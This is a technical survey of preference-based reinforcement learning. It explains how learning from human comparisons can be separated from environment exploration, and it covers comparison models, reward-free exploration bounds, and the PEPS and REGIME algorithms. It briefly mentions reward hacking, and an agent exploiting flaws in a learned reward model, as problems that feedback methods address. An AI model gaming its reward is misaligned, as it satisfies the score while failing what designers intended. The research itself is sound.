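# Separating human comparisons from environment samples in preference-based reinforcement learning

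## What are comparison queries and environment samples, and why count them separately?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that drives a robot, learns how to behave from a person's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries to maximise its total score under a reward function, a rule that scores every action. Good reward functions are hard to write. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) lists reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted, among the difficulties.

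Most people can tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even when they can't write down a formula for success or perform the task themselves. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) states that users find comparisons much easier to give than demonstrations, but that comparisons are far less informative. A method that learns from comparisons therefore needs many of them.

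In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. At that rate, the 700 answers used in each simulated robotics run would take between 35 minutes and an hour of human time. The agent's own practice takes much longer but needs little human attention. The paper describes systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, nearly all of it in a simulator with nobody watching, and the contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

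### The decision process

The theory describes the agent's situation as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a number H of steps. A transition rule P gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action, and a reward function r gives a number for each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

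Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a drink from a table that also holds a pan. The state consists of the arm's joint angles and the positions of the drinks and the pan. An action is a small movement of the joints. The transition rule gives the probabilities of where everything ends up after the movement, including the chance that the drink slips. After H movements, the episode ends and someone resets the table.

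A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, from step 1 to step H. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. The total reward r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Because the same policy can produce different trajectories in different episodes, we judge a policy by its value V(π), the average total reward over all the trajectories it can produce. For example, a policy that earns a total reward of 1 in 90% of episodes, and drops the carton and earns 0 in the rest, has value 0.9.

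At the start, the agent knows neither P nor r. It can learn about P by running episodes and watching what happens. It can't observe r in the environment, so it has to infer r from a person's answers.

### What one answer reveals

A comparison query shows a person two trajectories, τ⁰ and τ¹, and asks which is better. The answer is one bit: 1 if the person prefers τ¹, 0 if the person prefers τ⁰. To connect that bit with the hidden reward, nearly all the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the person prefers τ¹ with probability

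σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the two total rewards are equal, each trajectory is equally likely to be preferred. With a difference of 1, the trajectory with the higher total is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing queries on a limited budget, still uses this model.

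Because of the noise in this model, the frequency of the answers reflects the size of the difference in reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) show this with a small example in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and a second always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value, yet a person who never errs prefers its trajectory only one time in ten, because error-free answers show which total is larger but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the first policy wins about 52% of the comparisons, because it is strongly favoured when it earns 1, and its frequent losses are so narrow that those comparisons are close to coin flips. Real people fit the formula less well when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues had to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random,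 because human raters keep making mistakes however large the difference becomes.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no answer, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, since every episode has H steps and all totals shift by the same amount. But, as Xu and colleagues point out, it leaves the standard algorithms, which estimate value from observed rewards, without the input they need.

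Learning from comparisons would also be impractical if every state and action had an unrelated reward. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear in known features: r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ_h(s, a), θ_h⟩, where φ_h(s, a) is a list of d numbers that the agent can compute, θ_h is a list of d unknown weights for step h, and the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Some papers attach the features to the whole trajectory instead. For example, a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) described each trajectory of a Fetch robot by eight numbers, including the speed of the gripper, its maximum height, whether the drink was orange juice, water or milk, and whether the robot hit the pan. Eight unknown weights then determine every preference. If two trajectories differ only in whether the drink is juice or milk, the agent can learn from comparing them how the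 person ranks those drinks, but nothing about the pan.

With linear rewards, the probability of an answer depends on θ only through ⟨φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), θ⟩, where φ(τ) collects the features of the whole trajectory. Estimating the weights is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with feature differences as inputs and the person's binary answers as outputs. For richer reward classes, the dimension d has no direct meaning, and papers such as *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) replace it with a more general measure, the eluder dimension.

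One more quantity, κ, appears in almost every bound. Differentiating σ gives σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and hence

1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

The quantity 1/σ′(x) equals 4 at x = 0 and about 5.09 at x = 1. It is proportional to the number of answers needed to estimate the reward difference x to a given accuracy. If a person judged one pair n times independently and the agent estimated x from the frequency of the answers, the standard error would be roughly 1/√(n·σ′(x)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 400 answers when the trajectories are equally good and about 509 when their rewards differ by 1, because each answer adds less information when it is more predictable.

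κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all reward differences that can occur. If total rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the differences lie between −r_max and r_max, and κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max). (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, print 2r_max in the exponents, though their own definition gives r_max.) For rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, κ is a harmless 5.09, but it has no upper limit as the scale grows.

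### Two counts and two goals

Let N_tra be the number of trajectory pairs the agent collects from the environment, and N_hum the number of comparison queries a person answers. Each pair takes two episodes, or 2H steps. Xu and colleagues already counted environment steps and comparisons separately, because comparisons come from human workers and usually cost more. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, illustrate how scarce human feedback is with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences. They compare its roughly 30,000 instances of human feedback with its base model's training data, which was text from the whole internet.

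How large these numbers must be depends on the agent's goal. One goal is to output a good policy at the end of training. A policy π̂ is ε-optimal if V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε, where π* is the best policy in the class under consideration. An algorithm meets the goal if it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ fixed in advance. Mistakes during training, such as the arm knocking over the pan, don't count against it.

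The other goal is low regret, which charges for every bad episode. If the agent runs policies π_t⁰ and π_t¹ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = ½ Σ_t [(V(π*) − V(π_t⁰)) + (V(π*) − V(π_t¹))].

Wu and Sun omit the factor of one half. Chen and colleagues measure regret by how much the best policy's probability of beating the chosen policies exceeds one half. Pacchiano and colleagues show that regret measured this way and regret measured in reward agree up to constant factors when features and weights are bounded by 1.

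Regret is the natural measure if the arm is already working in someone's kitchen, but low regret does not by itself guarantee that the policy in use when learning stops is good. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) notes this and analyses the two goals separately. A regret bound still bounds the expected shortfall of a single policy, because a policy picked at random from the 2T policies has an expected shortfall of R_T/T. If regret grows like C√T, this shortfall is C/√T, which is at most ε once T reaches C²/ε².

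### The coupled loop

The early algorithms with proofs aimed at low regret and used both human comparisons and environment samples in every round. One example is the algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues for unknown transitions.

1. The agent fits the reward weights to all answers so far, and keeps every policy that could still be the best given the remaining uncertainty about rewards and transitions.
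2. From these it selects the two policies whose comparison promises to reduce that uncertainty most.
3. It runs each policy for one episode.
4. A person says which of the two trajectories is better.
5. The agent updates its estimates of the reward and of the transitions, and starts again.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues has the same skeleton, with general function classes in place of linear rewards and small tables of states.

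Each round's policies depend on the previous answer, so nobody can prepare the questions in advance or divide them among several people. The person has to wait while the agent runs its episodes, and the agent has to wait for the answer. At four seconds an answer, a million rounds would take 46 days of continuous answering. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call requiring feedback in every round impractical, and Zhan and colleagues say the same about the waiting.

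The loop also sets N_hum equal to N_tra, and this is the more expensive defect. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound which, with the horizon, the logarithms and a smaller term left out, grows like (κd + |S|√(|A|d))·√T, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. By the conversion above, an ε-optimal policy then takes on the order of

(|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε²

rounds, which is the count that Zhan and colleagues attribute to the algorithm, for trajectory pairs and human answers alike. The term κ²d² is the price of learning the reward. The term |S|²|A|d is the price of learning how the environment works. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 8 features and κ around 5, the reward term is 1,600 and the transition term 80 million. The missing constants make either number meaningless alone, but the ratio shows where the person's time goes.

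### Why transitions need no person

Almost all of that effort is wasted, and the reason lies in the probability model itself. Leave aside the agent's own choices of action, whose probabilities it knows. The probability of everything it has observed is then a product of two factors:

[product over all observed steps of P(next state | state, action)] × [product over all queries of the Bradley–Terry–Luce probability of the answer].

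The unknown transition rule appears only in the left factor, and the unknown reward weights appear only in the right one. Once the person sees the two trajectories, their answer depends only on the trajectories' rewards, so it contains no information about how likely the carton was to slip. An episode that nobody judges provides H transitions but no information about the reward. The agent can therefore run as many unjudged episodes as it needs to learn the transitions, and save the questions for learning the reward. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, goes as far as finishing all exploration before anyone answers a question.

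The two problems are still connected, because the agent can only ask a person to compare trajectories it can produce. To find out how much the person minds a collision with the pan, the agent needs a trajectory with a collision and a similar one without, and it can only produce these if it knows which movements lead to them. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason the problem is harder than a bandit, the one-state version in which the learner may compare any two options it likes. The agent therefore has to explore everything that might matter to the person before it knows what does.

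Christiano and colleagues offer some evidence against a complete separation. They ran policy training, querying and reward fitting in parallel, so no process had to wait for a particular answer. They found that gathering feedback during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward, which was a neural network trained on the current policy's behavior. An algorithm that makes all its queries after exploration must instead rely on broad exploration for this protection, which is much easier to ensure with eight known features than with raw video. Separation can also increase regret, because episodes used only for exploration may be bad ones. It is therefore best suited to finding an ε-optimal policy. Wu and Sun also want low regret, so they keep learning in rounds and let the agent decide after each pair of trajectories whether to request a comparison.

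Every query needs two trajectories to compare. When these come from the environment, N_hum can be far smaller than N_tra, but it can exceed N_tra only if people judge the same pair more than once or the agent re-pairs old trajectories. An agent can also generate trajectories with a learned model of the environment, as in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), so that its queries require no extra real interaction. A robot experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used an existing set of simulated kitchen trajectories, fitted the reward with ten queries, and ran only the top-ranked trajectories on the physical arm.

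## How does an agent explore with no reward, and what does that cost in episodes?

Random movement is a poor way to explore. If the arm can only reach a carton at the back of the table by making 20 particular movements in a row, and has ten possible movements at each step, moving at random will get it there once in 10²⁰ episodes on average. Provable algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning avoid this problem by steering the agent towards states where the reward might be high. Without a reward, the agent needs another way to choose where to go.

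*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the task into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and observes only states and actions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step and must compute an ε-optimal policy without running another episode. An adversary may choose the reward function after seeing the data. A method is judged by how many episodes K it needs. The paper studies the tabular case, where there are few enough states and actions to keep a table with one entry per state-action pair.

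### Reaching every state

Their algorithm replaces the missing reward with a series of artificial ones.

1. Pick a state s and a step h. Define a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 for everything else. A policy's value under this reward is the probability that it reaches s at step h.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the artificial reward for N₀ episodes. Jin and colleagues use EULER, which Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019. Keep all the policies it plays, but make each one choose its action at random once it arrives in s at step h.
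3. Repeat this for every combination of state and step, and pool the policies.
4. Run N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool.
5. Estimate each transition probability by the frequency in these N episodes.

When a reward function arrives, any standard planning method, such as value iteration, can compute the best policy for the estimated transitions.

The pooled data cover the environment evenly enough for this to work. For any given state and step, a policy drawn from the pool has probability 1/(|S|H) of having been trained to reach that state at that step. Policies trained to do so succeed, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy would, and then take each action with probability 1/|A|. The data therefore contain each state-action pair at least 1/(2|S||A|H) times as often as any policy could produce it.

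This can't hold for every state. If the carton balances on its edge once in a million episodes whatever the arm does, the agent will never learn what happens next. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above ε/(2|S|H²). There are at most |S|H such state-step pairs, and reaching one loses at most H in reward, so ignoring all of them lowers the expected reward by at most ε/2. EULER suits the remaining hard-to-reach states because its error shrinks when the best achievable value is small. If the best policy reaches a state with probability λ, EULER needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/λ to find a good route to it, whereas a cruder guarantee would give 1/λ².

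### Why one set of episodes serves every reward

The value of a policy is a weighted sum,

V(π) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a),

where q_h(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h. These probabilities depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. From accurate transitions, the agent can compute them for any policy, including policies it has never run, and then multiply by whatever reward it receives.

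Jin and colleagues prove that, after enough episodes, the estimated value V̂(π) is within ε of V(π) for all policies and all reward functions at once. The rest takes one line. Let π* be the best policy for the real environment and π̂ the best for the estimated one. Then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy under the estimated transitions. If the planner is only accurate to ε, the total becomes 3ε. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) defines its goal using the same idea, requiring that for any reward, the optimal policy for the estimated transitions be near-optimal in the real environment.

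An agent learning from comparisons needs to update its policy as each new batch of answers changes its estimate of the person's reward. Exploring without a reward lets it compute each new policy without running another episode.

### The price of not knowing the reward

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs on the order of

H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² + H⁷|S|⁴|A|/ε

episodes, up to logarithms. The second term comes from learning to reach each state, and it matters less as ε shrinks. With a known reward, the cost grows like |S||A|/ε², so ignorance of the reward costs a factor of |S|.

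The factor arises because an agent that knows the reward has less to learn about each action. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If the agent already knows the value of each next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, it only needs to estimate the average value, and its estimate has a standard error of at most 0.005. If an adversary instead assigns the values after seeing the data, giving 1 to every state that came up more often than expected and 0 to the others, the estimate is too high by about 0.13. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes roughly 640 times as many trials, because the agent has to learn the whole distribution over next states, which requires a number of trials proportional to |S|.

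Jin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. In their environment, known, deterministic moves lead to any of about |S|/4 states. From each of those, every action leads to one of a common set of final states with nearly equal probabilities, and the agent doesn't know the small deviations. Which deviations matter depends on the rewards in the final states, so an agent that must handle all rewards has to learn all the deviations. This takes on the order of |S||A|/ε² episodes for each of the |S|/4 states. Letting the reward accumulate in the final states multiplies the total by H², which gives Ω(H²|S|²|A|/ε²).

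The argument relies on exponentially many possible rewards. Jin and colleagues left open whether a single factor of |S| would be enough if the reward were fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, a setting that later papers call reward-agnostic exploration. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is enough for any number of fixed rewards that is polynomial in |S|, |A| and H, provided ε is small enough. In arguments of this kind, guaranteeing the result for m rewards at once multiplies the number of episodes by about log m. This increase is negligible for polynomially many rewards, but for exponentially many it brings back the extra factor of |S|.

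Li and colleagues explore with a mixture of policies instead of sending the agent to one state at a time. They choose the mixture that maximises the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of the logarithm of the estimated visiting probability (plus a tiny constant). Because of the logarithm, raising a visiting probability from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 10% to 20%, so the mixture favours rarely visited states and actions. The agent runs this mixture to collect its data. Once it has the reward, it plans pessimistically, lowering the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried.

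| Work | Year | Rewards covered | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2020 | all | H⁵\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² + H⁷\|S\|⁴\|A\|/ε |
| *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* | 2020 | all | H⁴\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | all | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε², for small ε |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | a fixed, limited set | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² + H⁶\|S\|⁴\|A\|⁴/ε |
| Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* | 2026 | a fixed, limited set | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² + H⁴\|S\|²\|A\|/ε |

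For a fixed set of rewards, no agent can improve on the leading term H³|S||A|/ε², even if it knows the reward from the start. The terms in 1/ε determine how small ε must be before that leading term dominates. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the leading term of Li and colleagues dominates only when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁶. Ridel and Cohen raise that threshold to 1/(H|S|), or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still a finer accuracy than a drink-fetching robot needs, and they acknowledge a remaining gap at coarse accuracy. They replace many separate learning runs with a single run on an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where n counts the earlier visits to that state-action pair at that step and c is a constant. The reward for a pair falls as visits accumulate, and every episode helps the agent map the whole environment.

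Ridel and Cohen also settle the reward-free case. Jin and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the transitions are the same at every step. Ridel and Cohen prove that Ω(H³|S|²|A|/ε²) episodes are necessary when the transitions may differ from step to step. In their environment, the agent can wait at the start, and the reward can depend on its leaving at one particular step, so the agent must learn the hidden probabilities separately for each of about H departure times. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 already matched this bound up to logarithmic factors.

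Although a person who compares trajectories has one reward function, the agent plans with an estimate of it, fitted to the person's answers about trajectories the agent has collected. If the agent also uses those trajectories to estimate transitions, the estimated reward depends on the transition data. The reward-agnostic rate requires fewer episodes, but Li and colleagues assume that rewards are generated independently of the data. The reward-free guarantee covers the dependent case without further argument.

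### Exploring by feature directions

A table is useless when the state consists of joint angles, because the arm never returns to exactly the same state. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study linear Markov decision processes, in which the transitions as well as the reward are linear in known features:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩,

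with μ_h unknown. If the features of one movement are the average of the features of two others, its distribution over next states is the average of theirs, so the agent can predict the result of a movement it has never tried. This is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward. The d features now have to describe the physics as well as the person's taste, so d may be far larger than the eight numbers that described the Fetch robot's trajectories.

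The agent no longer needs to visit every state, only to collect data in every direction of feature space. For each step h it keeps the matrix Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ, summed over the features it has observed at that step, and measures its uncertainty about a feature vector φ by φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. In the tabular case this is 1/(1 + n) for a state-action pair with n visits. The exploration then works like this:

1. The agent gives itself a reward proportional to the uncertainty of the feature vector it reaches, capped at 1.
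2. It runs a standard learning algorithm on this bonus, which shrinks in each direction as data accumulate there.
3. It drops the directions whose uncertainty has fallen below a tolerance, and starts a longer round on the rest.

The number of episodes roughly doubles from round to round, apart from the effect of the tolerance. After round i, no policy reaches the remaining directions with probability above 2⁻ⁱ. Because errors in such rare directions do little harm, Wagenmaker and colleagues let the tolerated error grow in proportion to 2ⁱ, so that the product of error and probability stays the same. Writing γ_i for that tolerated error, round i takes about 2ⁱd/γ_i² episodes, with γ_i² proportional to 4ⁱε²/(dH⁴). This comes to d²H⁴/(2ⁱε²), and the sum over all rounds is of order d²H⁴/ε². Repeating the procedure for each of the H steps gives

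O(d²H⁵/ε²)

episodes, up to logarithms and a term in 1/ε. Two groups had obtained bounds with d³ in 2020.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that Ω(d²H²/ε²) episodes are necessary, even for an agent that knows the reward from the start. Hiding the reward therefore doesn't increase the number of episodes needed in the worst case, apart from powers of H. Reward-free exploration still needs the extra factor of |S| in tabular problems. Every tabular problem is linear with d = |S||A|, but the lower bound concerns the hardest linear problems, and only in those does knowing the reward make no difference. Zhan and colleagues use exploration methods of this type as a building block in REGIME.

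### The first use with comparisons

In the same year as Jin and colleagues' paper, Xu and colleagues adapted the artificial reward for reaching a state to learning from comparisons. Jin and colleagues' planner needs reward values, so Xu and colleagues could not simply add comparisons to it. They find the best action in each state without estimating the reward, using a dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options through noisy pairwise comparisons.

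Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and it works backwards from the last step. To compare two actions at a state s, PPS takes each action once from s, follows the policy it has already found for the later steps, and asks the person which of the two partial trajectories is better. An error of ε/H at each step adds up to at most ε over the episode. Finding an action within ε/H of the best takes about |A|H²/ε² comparisons per state, or |S||A|H²/ε² across all states, up to logarithmic factors. Each comparison requires at most 2H simulated steps, so the total is about |S||A|H³/ε² steps.

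A real arm can't start wherever it likes. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) therefore runs EULER on the artificial reward for reaching s. Each time the arm arrives in s, it tries one of the two competing actions, and after two arrivals the person compares the results. Xu and colleagues analyse two ways of deciding when to stop asking, with values scaled to at most 1 and with costs in environment steps rather than episodes (logarithms omitted):

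| Stopping rule at each state | Comparisons | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once the action is accurate to about ε/H | H²\|S\|\|A\|/ε² | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε³ + H³\|S\|⁴\|A\|/ε |
| Compare until the exploration budget runs out | H\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² | H²\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² + H³\|S\|⁴\|A\|/ε |

Stopping early saves comparisons but takes more episodes, because there must be enough of them for the states that are hardest to reach. Using every arrival gives easily reached states more accuracy than they need, so the agent can accept less accuracy in rarely reached ones. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between comparisons and episodes. The trade-off exists only when ε is below roughly 1/|S|. Above that, the term H³|S|⁴|A|/ε dominates the number of steps under both rules, so stopping early saves comparisons without adding significantly to the steps.

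These guarantees depend on assumptions about comparisons between policies. Even when comparisons are noiseless, three policies can form a cycle in which each usually beats the next. In an example by Xu and colleagues, policy A earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.01, B always earns 0.02, and C earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B beats A 80% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the policy with the higher value wins more than half of the comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The bound for stopping early also needs strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X beats Z at least as reliably as X beats Y and as Y beats Z. The bound for using the whole budget further requires that X's margin over Z be at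 most the sum of X's margin over Y and Y's margin over Z.

The main assumption holds if the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula applies to the values of whole policies, or if transitions are deterministic and the formula applies to trajectories. It can fail when transitions are random and the formula applies to single trajectories, as it does in most later work. Suppose one policy earns 5 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.5. The first has the higher value, 0.75, but wins only 47% of comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens and a large win counts for little more than a moderate one. A dueling bandit would therefore choose the wrong policy, however many comparisons it received. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the curve is nearly straight and such reversals are tiny.

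PEPS is also restricted to tabular problems, where an answer about one state gives no information about any other. This increases the person's work as well as the agent's. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the smaller of the two comparison counts is 400 million before constant factors, even if the person's preferences depend on only eight numbers.

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on a 4 × 4 grid and on random environments with 20 states, using simulated answers. It mostly beat two earlier methods, but did no better on the grid when the answers were very noisy. The tests used a version with a fixed number of episodes that requests a comparison for every two trajectories, so they don't show whether counting comparisons separately from environment samples saves any human effort.

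PEPS also does not separate exploration from human comparisons in time. The trajectories compared at step h continue with the policy PEPS has already chosen for the later steps. That policy depends on the person's earlier answers, so the agent and the person still have to wait for each other, as in the coupled loop.

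## How can all exploration be finished before the first comparison is asked?

In LPbRL, the coupled loop of Pacchiano and colleagues, the agent has to wait for the person's answers, but a small change to the algorithm removes the wait.

LPbRL uses a policy's expected features, φ(π), which are the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. With linear rewards, V(π) = ⟨φ(π), θ⟩, so two policies with the same expected features have the same value whatever the person prefers. An agent that knows the transitions can compute φ(π) for any policy without running it. Among the policies that could still be the best, it picks the two whose expected features differ most, giving little weight to differences that earlier rounds have measured. It then adds the new difference to its record.

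The human's answers affect only the fitted weights and the list of surviving policies. The record contains feature differences but no answers. So if the agent picks from all policies instead of only the survivors, it can choose any number of pairs before asking for a comparison. Doing so gives up low regret, because LPbRL avoids running bad policies by discarding them.

REGIME (Zhan et al., ICLR 2024) consists of this change plus a separate stage for learning the transitions. It relies on optimal design, an idea from statistics. In a linear model with constant noise, the accuracy of an estimate depends on which measurements you take and not on their results, so you can plan them all in advance. Comparisons fit this only approximately, because an answer gives less information when one option is strongly preferred, and how strongly depends on the unknown weights. The analysis of REGIME therefore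 assumes that every answer carries the least information it could, a fraction 1/κ of the nominal amount, which puts κ into the bound.

### REGIME line by line

The inputs are a policy set Π, a target accuracy ε, a failure probability δ, the number of comparisons N, and a small positive number λ that keeps the first calculations well defined.

1. **Learn the transitions.** The agent runs a reward-free exploration method and obtains estimated transitions P̂.
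2. **Start the record.** It sets Σ̂₁ = λI, where I is the identity matrix.
3. **Choose N pairs of policies.** For n = 1 to N, it picks the two policies π⁰ and π¹ in Π with the largest ‖φ̂(π⁰) − φ̂(π¹)‖ in the norm ‖x‖ = √(xᵀΣ̂ₙ⁻¹x). Then, writing x for the chosen difference, it sets Σ̂ₙ₊₁ = Σ̂ₙ + xxᵀ.
4. **Collect trajectories.** It runs the two policies of each chosen pair once and stores the two trajectories.
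5. **Ask.** People judge all N stored pairs, in any order and at the same time.
6. **Fit the reward.** The agent finds the weights θ̂, within a known size limit, that make the N answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.
7. **Plan.** It outputs the policy in Π with the largest ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩.

Here φ̂(π) is the agent's estimate of φ(π), computed as if P̂ were the true transitions. All of step 3 is calculation and uses no episodes.

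Zhan and colleagues treat the exploration method in step 1 as an oracle, meaning that they specify only what it must deliver. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, for every policy π in Π and every step h, it must satisfy

E_π[ Σ_{s′} |P̂_h(s′ | s, a) − P_h(s′ | s, a)| ] ≤ ε′,

and the estimated probabilities of the starting states must be equally accurate. The average runs over the states and actions that π reaches in the real environment. P̂ can therefore be badly wrong about a carton balanced on its edge, as long as no policy gets there often.

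The trajectories in step 4 come from the real environment, so the agent knows the exact features of whatever the person judges. Errors in P̂ can only lead it to choose slightly worse pairs and to plan slightly worse at the end. Step 7 does not have to use P̂, because any efficient reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise the learned reward instead. This takes more episodes but no more answers. An engineer can also refit the reward and rerun the planning with other settings without collecting more answers.

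Step 3 requires finding a maximum over all pairs of policies. The theory assumes that the agent can do this, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call the problem intractable.

### Three choices by hand

Suppose that two features describe each trajectory of the robot arm: whether it delivers the drink, and whether it hits the pan. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are three policies:

- Wait never moves, so its expected features are (0, 0).
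- Careful delivers the drink in 80% of episodes and never hits the pan: (0.8, 0).
- Direct delivers just as often but hits the pan in 60% of episodes: (0.8, 0.6).

Setting λ = 1 gives Σ̂₁ = I, so the squared norm of a difference is its squared length. This is 0.64 for Careful against Wait, 0.36 for Direct against Careful, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for Direct against Wait. The agent chooses the last pair, which has the largest value.

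With x = (0.8, 0.6), the matrix xxᵀ has the rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). Adding it to I gives

Σ̂₂ = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 1.36], with the inverse [0.68, −0.24; −0.24, 0.82].

The squared norm for Careful against Wait falls to 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.44, and for Direct against Careful to 0.36 × 0.82 = 0.30. The squared norm for Direct against Wait has halved to 0.50 but is still the largest, so the agent chooses that pair again.

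Σ̂₃ is now [2.28, 0.96; 0.96, 1.72], and its inverse is [0.573, −0.32; −0.32, 0.76]. The value for Direct against Wait has fallen to 0.33, while the value for Careful against Wait is 0.64 × 0.573 = 0.37, so the third comparison is Careful against Wait.

| Squared norm | Before choice 1 | Before choice 2 | Before choice 3 | Before choice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against Wait | **1.00** | **0.50** | 0.33 | **0.30** |
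| Careful against Wait | 0.64 | 0.44 | **0.37** | 0.27 |
| Direct against Careful | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The switch makes sense because comparing Direct with Wait is informative only about 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, where θ₁ is the weight of a delivered drink and θ₂ the weight of a collision. Someone who prefers Wait may hate collisions or may not want the drink. Comparing Careful with Wait isolates θ₁. The agent made the switch without any information about the person's preferences.

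The person judges single trajectories, though, and a single run of Direct either hits the pan or doesn't. The observed differences are vectors such as (1, 1) or (1, 0), scattered around their average of (0.8, 0.6). The scatter helps on average, because the expected xxᵀ for single trajectories equals xxᵀ for the averages plus the covariance of the scatter. But the agent could draw an unlucky sample, and the proof has to allow for that.

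### Why N comparisons are enough

Let R be an upper bound on the length of the feature vector at any step and B an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues requires λ ≥ 4HR², transitions accurate to ε′ ≤ ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)), and

N of order λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. REGIME then outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in N, and neither does the size of the policy set.

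Assume first that the agent knows the transitions. Because π̂ is the best policy under the estimated weights θ̂, the value it loses against π* is at most

⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ* − θ̂⟩,

where θ* are the true weights. An error in the weights costs value only in directions in which the two policies differ. If both policies always avoid the pan, a wrong estimate of how much the person minds collisions does no harm.

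The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this expression by a product U · E. U is the norm of φ(π*) − φ(π̂) under Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the matrix after all N choices. It is large if the chosen pairs cover that difference poorly. E is the norm of θ* − θ̂ under Σ, which adds up the squared errors that θ̂ makes on the chosen pairs.

π* and π̂ are unknown during exploration, so U must be small for every pair of policies, and the greedy choice achieves this. Suppose some pair were still very uncertain at the end. Uncertainty never rises as the record grows, so that pair was at least as uncertain in every earlier round. The agent chose the most uncertain pair in each round, so all N chosen pairs were at least that uncertain when chosen.

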